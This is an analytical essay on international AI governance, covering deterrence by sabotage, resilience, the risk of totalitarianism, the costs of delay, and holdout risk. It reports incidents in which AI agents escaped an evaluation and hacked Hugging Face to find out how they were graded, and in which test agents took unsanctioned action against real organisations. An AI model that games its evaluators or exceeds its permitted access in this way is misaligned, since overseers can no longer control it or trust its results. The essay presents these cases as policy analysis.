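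A state practising MAIM attacks to prevent something that has not yet happened, whereas a nuclear power retaliates after a strike. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore think it matters less whether the victim can identify the attacker, since fear of sabotage can discourage a project regardless of who the saboteur is.

The threat alone might start a war, so the strategy includes conditions to keep it stable:

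- Governments explain which projects they would attack and keep discussing where the line lies.
- They agree on a ladder of responses that begins with mild interference, so that a rival has time to back down.
- They avoid protecting data centres so heavily that others take it as preparation for a bid for dominance.
- They make their projects visible to each other, through inspections for example, so that nobody has to guess.

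A red line is an activity that would provoke sabotage. The main example is fully autonomous AI research, in which many AI systems design their successors without people. Critics doubt that a rival could detect this in time. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis, giving his own view rather than the institute's, calls it about the latest possible moment to react. The last stage could be very quick, and a foreign government would have to judge from a distance capabilities that even developers struggle to predict. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put months or years between autonomous research and superintelligence, and that inspections would make earlier red lines possible.

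Abecassis argues that this answer is circular, because states need inspections to know when to carry out the threat but are supposed to obtain the inspections by making it. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with ordinary spying and add inspections later, which avoids the problem only if spies can learn enough at the start. Spies may well be able to spot today's enormous data centres, but they would find it much harder to learn what the AI systems inside are doing.

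The red lines may also be too vague. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, lists a clear red line among the things that make nuclear deterrence work, since everyone knows when a nuclear attack has happened. Machines could take over AI research gradually, with no single step that obviously justified an attack. Developments since the summer of 2026 partly support this. Amodei says that AI has been speeding up the development of its own successors, but people still direct the work, and it is hard to say how much less they would have to do before the research counted as autonomous.

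Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can tolerate some ambiguity. The United States has never specified how damaging a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has brought down its power grid. This is a fair point about how governments respond to uncertainty. But both sides can see a blackout, whereas a rival might believe that its research had not crossed a line when others thought it had.

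More basically, sabotage might not deter anyone. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably hit only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. Developers can restore a corrupted model from an earlier copy. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China routinely sabotage each other, and both continue more slowly. In a passage quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues add that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well risk continuing.

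Let *q* be the chance that the project survives sabotage, *V* the value of success and *C* the loss from a failed attempt, including wasted money and any further retaliation. If stopping is worth nothing, carrying on is worth *qV* − (1 − *q*)*C*, so the threat of sabotage works only if *C* is greater than *qV*/(1 − *q*). If one project in ten survives, the loss from failure has to be more than a ninth of the value of success. When success means dominating the world, destroying some chips would probably not cause a loss that large.

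The attacker could raise *C* by threatening cities, power grids or armed forces, but that would turn a campaign against data centres into a threat of general war. Abecassis makes the same point in terms of deterrence theory. Strategists usually consider denying a rival success more stable than threatening punishment, but sabotage may not do enough to stop a rival, in which case MAIM would have to rely on punishment.

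Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. Sabotage and the expense of guarding against it would slow a determined rival, and threats against autonomous research in particular might steer the rival towards safer methods. If the rival continued anyway, other states would know its intentions. These are real benefits, but a treaty's supporters want much more than to slow a dangerous project, and states might learn a rival's intentions too late to act on them.

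The last major criticism is that mistakes could start a war. Rehman and colleagues fear that a government with poor intelligence would attack a harmless project, and Jason Ross Arnold fears that a sudden advance would take rivals by surprise. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence creates these dangers, with or without MAIM, and that agreed warnings and gradual responses reduce them. Their reply is a good reason to prefer MAIM to an unregulated race, but not to a treaty, which could include the same precautions.

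Deterrence also conflicts with the argument from a national lead. A leader has to protect its models and data centres from foreign states, but MAIM depends on those states being able to damage them. Chip controls can make matters worse by leaving a rival with no project of its own. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country such as Russia might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' AI. A government that wanted both a commanding lead and stable deterrence would therefore have to limit the lead or its defences, and persuade its rivals that it had done so.

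### How much of a regime remains

A state that relied only on its own lead would need no international rules, though it would still need binding rules for its own companies. Using chips as leverage comes closer to a regime. Washington's November rule, like its earlier export controls, is domestic law that no other state has accepted. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, however, would be an enforceable international regime, with common safeguards, inspectors and a serious penalty for breaking the rules. It could also be binding, but it would not be global, at least at first, because China would probably stay outside.

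Hendrycks and Khoja say that the simplest forms of MAIM deterrence need no new treaties, but that more stable forms include verification and enforcement. They expect states to accept inspections only under pressure, and they present deterrence partly as a way to reach enforceable agreements.

Deterrence also shares many of its tools, including sabotage, with the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Abecassis, who later helped write that draft, proposed moving the red lines back to the making of advanced chips and their concentration in data centres, which inspectors could see much earlier. The treaty would add to deterrence limits that the United States and China both accept in writing, and a council where they could argue about a suspected breach, although either could still attack first.

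Supporters of a treaty can fairly say that power restrains states better when they agree on what it may be used for and can check what others are doing. But they haven't shown that such an agreement must be legally binding. The United States and China might keep to an unwritten understanding for years if each could detect and punish the other's breaches. Other countries would have no say in what that understanding allowed, even though an attack on a data centre or a failure to stop a dangerous project could harm them too.

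## The view that a global regime would do more harm than good

Opponents of a global regime fear that a written agreement, with inspectors and penalties, would be worse than an unwritten understanding between two powers. Some think the world doesn't need a regime, because ordinary defences can cope with AI and restrictions would weaken them. Others accept that it may need one, but think the power the regime requires, or the progress it delays, would do more harm than the danger it removes. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* makes both objections to world government, arguing that the world's problems don't require it and that it could decay into totalitarianism.

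A serious AI accident would weaken the argument that a global regime is unnecessary, but it would do much less to reassure people who fear the regime's power, because frightened governments and voters give up freedoms more readily.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case that a global regime is unnecessary. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society, but over decades, and they think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

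The argument starts with the difference between inventing an AI method, building a product from it and getting people to rely on the product. Invention can be fast while the other two steps are slow. Electricity did little to raise productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their factories around it. Where mistakes can cause serious harm, safety concerns slow adoption further. The health software company Epic sold a tool for detecting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had made.

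If AI causes harm when people use it, the best defences are at the point of use. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish marketing from fraud, because the rest of the fraudster's plan exists only in the fraudster's software. A model strict enough to refuse the request would also refuse honest users. Spam filters, safer browsers and staff training stop the fraud whoever wrote the email. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biological weapons, where they would screen purchases of dangerous materials. They also apply it to AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, since a well-defended power grid resists attacks from these systems as well as from people.

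They use the word nonproliferation for any policy that limits who can obtain powerful AI, including export controls, licences and bans on open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). They think such policies will fail because the methods are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would need increasingly intrusive surveillance to enforce them. They also think the policies would concentrate the technology in a few companies. If thousands of products depended on one company's model, a single flaw in it would expose all of them, as flaws in Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread in the 2000s. A society that had relied on restriction would also have few other defences when somebody leaked or copied a restricted model.

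Narayanan and Kapoor favor investing in resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and recover from it. Most of their proposals, such as early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, would help however AI develops. But they also want governments to promote open models and let several regulators compete. They admit that these steps could make a superintelligence harder to control, and that nonproliferation might be necessary against one. Their claim that a global regime is unnecessary therefore depends on AI remaining a normal technology.

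They give no probability for that because they think such figures have no sound basis. They recommend policies that would do little harm if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Most of the policies they list easily meet this standard, but promoting open models does not. They suggest doing so cautiously and staying ready to change course, but nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

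### How the argument changed in 2026

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, took up the question of whether AI is normal. He was persuaded about jobs but not about safety, because AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't foresee. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They call a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it has these features:

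- It restricts an activity because of harms that people expect, not harms that have happened.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as companies whose tools criminals might misuse.
- It bypasses normal government, for example through an emergency order.

By these standards, a treaty is less extraordinary than it sounds. It would be precautionary, but parliaments usually have to approve treaties, which is a slower and more open process than issuing an executive order. A developer that loses control of its own system is also directly responsible for the harm, so a rule that stops the developer does not punish a bystander.

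Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that restriction would achieve much. Nuclear controls have required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and they worked only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They think AI has no ingredient that hard to replace and that rivals can match the best models within months. To keep a dangerous capability scarce, governments would have to control open models, then the release of new ones, then perhaps the movement of researchers between countries. The next powerful technology would bring the same demands. They recall that the American government tried in the 1990s to restrict encryption software, which online banking now depends on, and later gave up.

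The gap of a few months between leaders and followers is measured while the leaders keep advancing. If the United States, China and the followers all accepted a limit, the followers would also have to stop when they reached it, so the gap doesn't show how long the limit would last. But Kapoor and Narayanan are probably right that enforcement would spread. MIRI's draft treaty would ban some research and track researchers' employment because limits on chips would not be enough.

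That summer's incidents were a harder test for their view. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference talk from July, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework held "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement broke the pattern. People soon learned that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had reached the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. OpenAI had not sold these agents to anyone, so slow adoption gave no protection.

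In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) conceded in September that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test a model, relied too much on companies to take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI could improve at cyberattacks. They now support urgent technical and policy measures. They think companies should be liable for what their AI agents do, and that standards for how companies govern themselves should be a main way to slow frontier AI development. They would put extra money into control, meaning methods that contain an AI system even if it has bad aims, ahead of research on giving AI good aims.

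These concessions bring them much closer to supporters of regulation, since a frontier regime would contain rules on development and testing, but they still do not ask for a global regime. They argue that known control methods would have stopped the Hugging Face attack. They also argue that the incidents support their expectation of continuity, because the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from doing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. That is some comfort, but people mostly learn about the agents that hide badly, so the incidents are little evidence of how soon anyone would notice an agent that hides well.

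The same attack also supports the case for resilience, because it showed that restrictions on access can hurt defenders. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's frontier models to defend itself and had to turn to Chinese ones. More than 40 companies and other organisations then formed an alliance, led by Nvidia, to share open security tools. A regime could avoid much of this harm by limiting new training and leaving existing models in use, as Scher and colleagues propose, or by giving defenders early access. Neither measure helps if an attacker has a newer model than the treaty allows defenders to build.

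The case for resilience also doesn't depend on AI being a normal technology. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes it like earlier technologies. Its author may still agree with Narayanan and Kapoor's policies, because adversaries are improving their attacks and it would be too dangerous for the West to slow its defences. A supporter of a treaty could also adopt most of the resilience programme, and would need it if the treaty failed. Supporters of a treaty and supporters of resilience disagree mainly about open models and about whether anyone should have the authority to stop a training run.

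### A power that nobody outside could check

The economist Bryan Caplan explained why a global authority might be dangerous in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). Totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, yet most did not last long. Caplan denies that they fell because their systems didn't work. Stalin and Mao were secure while millions of their people starved, and both ruled until they died. Their systems softened under successors who no longer wanted to sacrifice lives and wealth to maintain them.

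Those successors had lost faith partly because they could see richer and freer countries abroad. A regime could shut out the world, as North Korea does, but it would then fall behind and might become weak enough for its neighbours to overthrow. A totalitarian world state would face neither risk, because its officials would have no better society to compare with their own and it could stagnate for centuries without losing to a rival. Future technology could also help it survive, for example by detecting secret sceptics in the ruling party or by keeping a dictator alive indefinitely.

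Caplan describes how such a state could arise without anyone setting out to build it. Governments create a global environmental agency, which needs control over much of each country's economy to meet its goals and gradually turns into a political union. The risk of totalitarianism rises whenever a large movement believes that only great sacrifices can avert a grave danger, so there may be a trade-off between preventing tyranny and preventing other catastrophes. A captured authority might also be bad at its original job. People in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, and Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade.

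Bostrom conceded much of this when he argued that a vulnerable world might need strong global governance. He wrote that a harmful ideology or interest group might capture a world government and permanently end political progress, because nobody could try an alternative and show that it worked better. His critics sometimes overlook this concession. When *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argued against his remedy, a commenter pointed out that Bostrom would agree that the risks of totalitarianism are enormous.

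In correspondence with Caplan, Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system of states. Caplan replied that any world government would start out democratic but had at least a modest chance of not staying so, and by then no free countries would be left as a safety valve. The Cato Institute adds that people could not escape a world government's policies by moving abroad.

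Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand, a figure he repeated in a post for Econlib (2008). He admitted that this was partly guesswork. The estimate covers every route to such a government, so an opponent of an AI regime also needs to estimate how much the regime would add to the risk. Suppose it raised the chance from 5 to 7.5 percent. If lasting tyranny is as bad as extinction, that increase would outweigh the benefit of a regime that lowered the risk of extinction by 2 percentage points, but not of one that lowered it by 20. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous enough can therefore accept Caplan's whole argument and still want a regime.

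Doing without a regime also carries a risk of tyranny. Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, answered a similar warning about government power by pointing out that "there are also risks of anarchy". Bostrom thought that whoever made a breakthrough in AI might use it to subjugate everyone else. In 2008, Caplan found this highly implausible because he thought modern communications would prevent anyone from keeping the breakthrough to themselves for long. Strategists who want a commanding national lead in AI are assuming that a country could keep such an advantage.

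### What safeguards can do about power

Under all the main proposals for an AI treaty, countries would keep their own governments, armies and economies rather than join a world government, so people could still compare one society with another and move between them. Caplan's argument applies to what a regime might become, which is why supporters of a regime stress a narrow scope.

A narrow regime may suit AI quite well, because frontier training needs specialised equipment from a few suppliers. In a discussion headed *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, one commenter doubts that controlling dangerous research would require an Orwellian state, since computer manufacturing already has bottlenecks that a government could use. But the commenter also imagines the United States secretly monitoring all research that involves computers, which shows how easily a narrow bottleneck could support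 broad surveillance.

The scope could also widen for practical reasons. In a talk on MIRI's treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher acknowledged that inspectors may find it hard to tell dangerous AI work from harmless work. If they can't tell, they will want to see more of it. A treaty can limit inspectors to large data centres, but if better methods let people train dangerous models on ordinary computers, the authority will have to either monitor far more people or fail.

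Shared control would make it harder for one country to seize the institution. In MIRI's draft, the United States and China could each block decisions. That protects them from each other but gives no other country a veto, and the two might agree to keep the rest behind. Giving more countries a vote would help those countries, but it would also slow urgent decisions and give the United States and China less reason to join.

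Fear of entrenchment already affects the debate. In September 2026, when the heads of American AI companies called for a slowdown, China dismissed the idea as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. A limit on new training would favour whoever was ahead when it began. Negotiators could ask the leader to share its models or accept a stricter limit until others caught up, but the leader would then have less reason to sign.

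A time limit would force governments to renew the authority's powers or let them lapse. This would restrain an institution that slowly outgrows its purpose. It would be much less effective against one that somebody has already captured, since the captors might control the renewal vote, and the registers of chips and researchers would still exist after the treaty expired.

### The price of delay

Bostrom (2026) has since argued, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that delay can itself be deadly. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone now alive will eventually die and superintelligence might cure ageing and disease. Considering only the interests of people who already exist, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

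Let *p* be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, *a* the years a person can expect to live without it, and *b* the years they can expect if it goes well. Building superintelligence raises their life expectancy when (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *a*, or when *p* is less than 1 − *a*/*b*. Bostrom's simplest model puts this limit at about 97 percent. That requires *b* to be about 33 times *a*, so a person with 40 years left would have to expect more than 1,300 if all went well. Bostrom says the model doesn't show that such a risk is acceptable, since it ignores who gains and assumes that a person's thousandth year is worth as much as the coming one. His other models account for some of these points.

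The simple model compares building superintelligence with never building it, but most proposed regimes would only delay it. Roughly 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or about 0.75 percent. If superintelligence could have saved them all, a year's delay harms existing people about as much as a 0.75-percentage-point rise in the risk of extinction. By this count, a delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than that for each year it lasts. Amodei hopes that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger. If it did, and if the danger is now near the 10 to 25 percent he has given, the delay would easily be worthwhile.

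A longer delay needs stronger evidence. In July the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed putting off superintelligence until 2040, as reported in Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan is for a temporary pause by the United States and China. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2027, the delay would last 13 years and would have to lower the risk by about 10 percentage points. On Bostrom's terms, someone who puts the risk at 30 percent might accept that delay, but someone who puts it at 5 percent could not. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group were "not exactly de-growthers" and that people must avoid the risks if they want to enjoy the growth.

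Critics reject the way *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* frames the question. In the online discussion of the paper, one complained that its calculation leaves out almost every moral and practical problem, and that people would still quote it in favour of haste. Bostrom answered that he was examining one element of a complicated ethical question and would not endorse this view all things considered. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström read the paper as mostly supporting a rush to superintelligence, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Anyone who also counts future generations will accept much longer delays, because extinction would prevent those people from ever living, while a delay mostly makes them wait for better medicine.

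There is no comparably explicit estimate of the economic growth that would be lost under a global regime. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours, which implied a rise in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Use has grown since then. A treaty that left existing models available would preserve these gains and prevent only those that newer models could add. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations take decades to absorb a technology, a short halt to frontier development would reduce growth relatively little, because businesses would still be learning to use existing models. The argument from slow adoption therefore weakens the argument from lost growth.

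### Access and rules that age

Much of the burden of a regime could fall on countries that have never built a frontier model and would have little influence over the limits. In an article from the National University of Singapore (2026), the writer says of Singapore and its neighbours that "the pause debate is not ours to drive", and worries that they may lose the human skills they need to take part in governing AI. If rich countries also controlled which states could buy chips, as several proposals suggest, they could use safety rules to preserve their economic advantage.

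Defenders would offer poorer countries guaranteed access to approved models, computing power and a share of the profits. This addresses the complaint about benefits reasonably well, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that countries differ greatly in their ability to spread an innovation through the economy, so a guarantee would also have to pay for training, data and reliable electricity. The offer does not address the complaint about status, because a country that receives AI on terms set elsewhere depends on a supplier that can change them.

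Rules can also preserve the wrong categories. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise laws that treat all of insurance or hiring as high-risk, because tasks within a field range from deciding someone's claim to reading scanned forms. Laws that recognise only two kinds of decision, those with a human in the loop and those without, may discourage newer forms of oversight that fall in between. Such mistakes would be especially hard to correct in a global treaty. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that regulation needs to be flexible, not that governments should avoid it.

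The usual remedy is to put principles in the treaty and let a technical body update the details. That keeps the rules current but gives officials more discretion over what everyone may build, which people who fear capture want to avoid. Detailed limits in the treaty would restrain those officials but would go out of date sooner. Supporters of international action know that such choices matter. A signatory of *Pacing the Frontier* commented that the work had to be international and done well, because "a bad implementation can make things worse".

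## Whether one careless developer can endanger everyone

The number of countries a regime must include depends largely on how far the harm from one developer's failure can spread. Advocates of a ban assume that a single failure could kill people everywhere. If so, even excellent rules at home would not protect a country from a careless developer abroad.

### How countries supply a shared good

Economists describe protection from a worldwide danger as a global public good, because every country benefits from it whether or not it helped to pay. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that contributions to a public good can combine in different ways. He imagined a low island where each resident builds the sea wall on their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest wall, so the residents who built high walls are no safer than the one who built the lowest. Scott Barrett's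 book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applied this kind of analysis to international problems. In the table, *s* stands for each country's effort.

| What decides the supply | Total supply | Example | Closest match in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of efforts | *s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub> + … | Cutting greenhouse gases | Reducing fraud and other harms that add up |
| Weakest link | The smallest *s* | Eradicating smallpox | Preventing the escape of a system that could spread worldwide, or the publication of a dangerous model |
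| Single best effort | The largest *s* | Deflecting an asteroid | Discovering how to make AI reliably safe |

A country that stays out of a climate agreement withholds only its own share of the effort. But smallpox could have returned from any country that still had it, so the eradication campaign had to continue until it ended the last natural outbreak, in Somalia in 1977. Deflecting an asteroid requires no treaty if one country is able and willing to do it.

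Many AI problems depend on both the most successful developer and the least careful one. One laboratory could discover a reliable safety method and publish it for everyone, but each developer would still have to use it. Probabilities describe accidents better than the weakest-link model does, because a careless developer may be lucky and a careful one unlucky.

### Ten developers and one holdout

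Suppose ten developers each have a 2 percent chance per year of causing a global catastrophe, and their failures are independent. The chance that none of them causes one in a given year is 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or 81.7 percent, so the chance of a catastrophe is 18.3 percent. Now suppose nine of them join a regime and cut their risk to 0.1 percent each. The last column assumes that the yearly risks stay the same for a decade.

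| Developers' yearly risks | Total in one year | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All ten at 2% | 18.3% | 86.7% |
| Nine at 0.1%, holdout at 2% | 2.9% | 25.3% |
| Nine at 0.1%, holdout at 20% | 20.7% | 90.2% |
| All ten at 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If the holdout carries on as before, the other nine developers still achieve almost nine tenths of the reduction in risk that full membership would bring, which is a strong case for starting without everyone. The holdout's risk would have to rise to about 17.6 percent to cancel that reduction. At 20 percent, the total risk is higher than before the regime existed, and nearly all of it comes from the holdout.

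The case for universal membership therefore depends on how dangerous the holdout is. The risk it poses is the product of three chances: that it has a system capable of causing a catastrophe, that it then loses control of the system or lets somebody misuse it, and that nobody else contains the damage. For example, a developer that certainly has such a system, with a 40 percent chance of losing control or allowing misuse and a 50 percent chance that others fail to contain the damage, poses a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. If the same developer had only a 10 percent chance of having such a system, the risk would be 2 percent. A country with no capable developers can stay outside without adding much danger, provided it doesn't become a refuge for developers from elsewhere.

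The assumption that developers' risks are independent omits several factors. Developers use similar methods, so the same hidden flaw could affect them all. In the extreme case, where all ten fail in the same year or none does, the total risk is only 2 percent, the same as each developer's own risk, but one company's extra care might not address the flaw. The holdout may also respond to the regime. It could hire researchers who are frustrated by the limits and move faster, or slow down because its rivals have. A small accident at one company could make the others more careful. The number of developers is also not fixed at ten, because capabilities spread.

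### How quickly capability spreads

Several American companies are close together at the frontier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, ahead of both. If models only slightly more capable than these were dangerous, three companies might build them within months of each other.

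Chinese developers are further back. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American, and that Chinese models trailed by 4 to 14 months, or seven on average, in data up to about December 2025. The US government's testing centre later put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) suggests the two countries are much closer, citing a gap of 2.7 percent in Stanford University's AI Index. These findings may be compatible, since a small difference in test scores can take months to close.

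Open-weight models matter more for the holdout problem because a careless group can download one instead of training its own. Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months between the best open-weight and closed models from January to May 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, made a similar comparison on 3 December by finding when a closed model first reached each open model's score. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

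Both figures may be too low. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzed 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how it handles unfamiliar work.

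Measurements of the gap between open and closed models roughly agree for cyberattacks, the clearest current example of a dangerous capability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading open-weight models in mid-2026, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put them 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* gave a figure near the top of AISI's 4-to-7-month range for a newer open model, so it isn't clear that the gap is still shrinking.

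A model a few months behind the frontier can still be much less capable. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports a February estimate by AISI that the length of cyber tasks frontier models can complete with 80 percent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a frontier model can complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as a model 4 to 7 months behind can.

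Training a frontier model from scratch is still too expensive for most organisations. In a 2024 paper, Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 each year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. But matching an old frontier model gets cheaper over time. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, as in the estimate behind MIRI's draft treaty, a capability that costs $1 billion to train today will cost about $110 million in two years and $12 million in four, even if the price of computation stays the same.

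Using someone else's model costs far less. AISI's standard test run against a simulated network cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

AISI points out that users of an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards, and that the developer cannot monitor or ban them. Developers can try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. AISI found this effective for open-weight protein models, but users might undo it with further training.

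These measurements suggest that a regime limited to the present leaders would have less than a year before others reached the same level, if the followers kept up their pace. The followers might slow down, because some of them learn from the leaders' models, and chip controls could delay them further. Even so, AI is very close to a weakest-link problem in one respect, because a single developer that published a dangerous model would create many new holdouts at once, most of whom no government could identify.

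### Whether careful developers could contain the damage

Some critics of a universal regime reply that careful developers would have more capable AI than a careless one, and could use it to repair weaknesses in advance, detect a rogue system and shut it out. On this view, the lag of open-weight models helps protect everyone. AISI calls the gap a "preparation time" for defenders. If containment worked well enough, safety would depend mainly on the best effort anyone made, and the leading countries would not need every holdout to agree.

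Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in November that AI was helping people find and fix software flaws faster than ever. In *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes him as saying that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. Software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but in September Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

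That changed within two months. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, partly because capable open models had become cheap. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, so ordinary security measures would still stop many of them. That is encouraging for well-run organisations, but a great many others neglect these measures.

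However, defence depends only partly on the best single effort. One team can write a patch for the whole world, but each hospital and power company has to install it. A published fix can also help attackers who act before users receive it. Epoch AI reported in October that an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. One plausible reason is that an attacker loses little when an AI agent crashes somebody else's network, while a defender's agent could, by mistake, shut down the service it was protecting.

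The most striking results on the attacking side came on 1 December in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 attempts that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. No model had completed AISI's earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April, when one succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

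The conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Models also still fail against some targets. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 39 percent success rate on hard challenges but no successes at the highest level.

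AISI's result is strong evidence that AI can now defeat a good but static defence. It is much weaker evidence about a network that an equally capable AI is actively guarding, which is the case that matters most for containment. Defenders may not have long to prepare such defences. If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind, anyone could download a model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027. But AISI warned in its mid-2026 study that the past lag does not show whether open models will match the latest jumps in ability.

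Containment also requires more than skill at computer security. If the rogue system ran on servers in another country, defenders would need that government's cooperation or have to attack the servers without it. A pathogen designed with AI's help would be even harder to contain, because a vaccine must still be tested, manufactured and distributed, however quickly AI designs it. Careful developers would also have to stay ahead even though their precautions take time.

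They would also need defensive AI that they could trust. During a routine cyber test at AISI this year, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI says the test covered seven models and 122 runs. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its controls. AISI exists to study such risks and OpenAI has a large safety staff, so even fairly careful organisations may find it hard to reach the 0.1 percent in the example.

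### How hard it is to make advanced AI safe

How much a developer can lower its risk through care depends on how hard the safety problem is. Experts disagree about this more than about almost anything else in the debate. Yudkowsky and Soares think current methods cannot make a superintelligence safe, while Amodei hopes more research would help a great deal. The table applies three possible answers to the ten developers, using invented yearly risks.

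| How hard safety is | Risk with care | Risk without care | Total, nine careful and one careless | Total, all ten careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Hard but achievable | 0.1% | 20% | 20.7% | 1.0% |
| Beyond present methods | 15% | 20% | 81.5% | 80.3% |

Persuading the last developer to be careful matters a great deal in the middle case and very little in the others. If safety is easy, even a careless developer is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and national law may be enough. If present methods can't make AI safe, a worldwide regime that only required good practice would leave almost all the danger in place, and developers would have to stop to remove it. If nine stopped, the total risk would fall to the holdout's 20 percent, and the holdout's choice would again be decisive.

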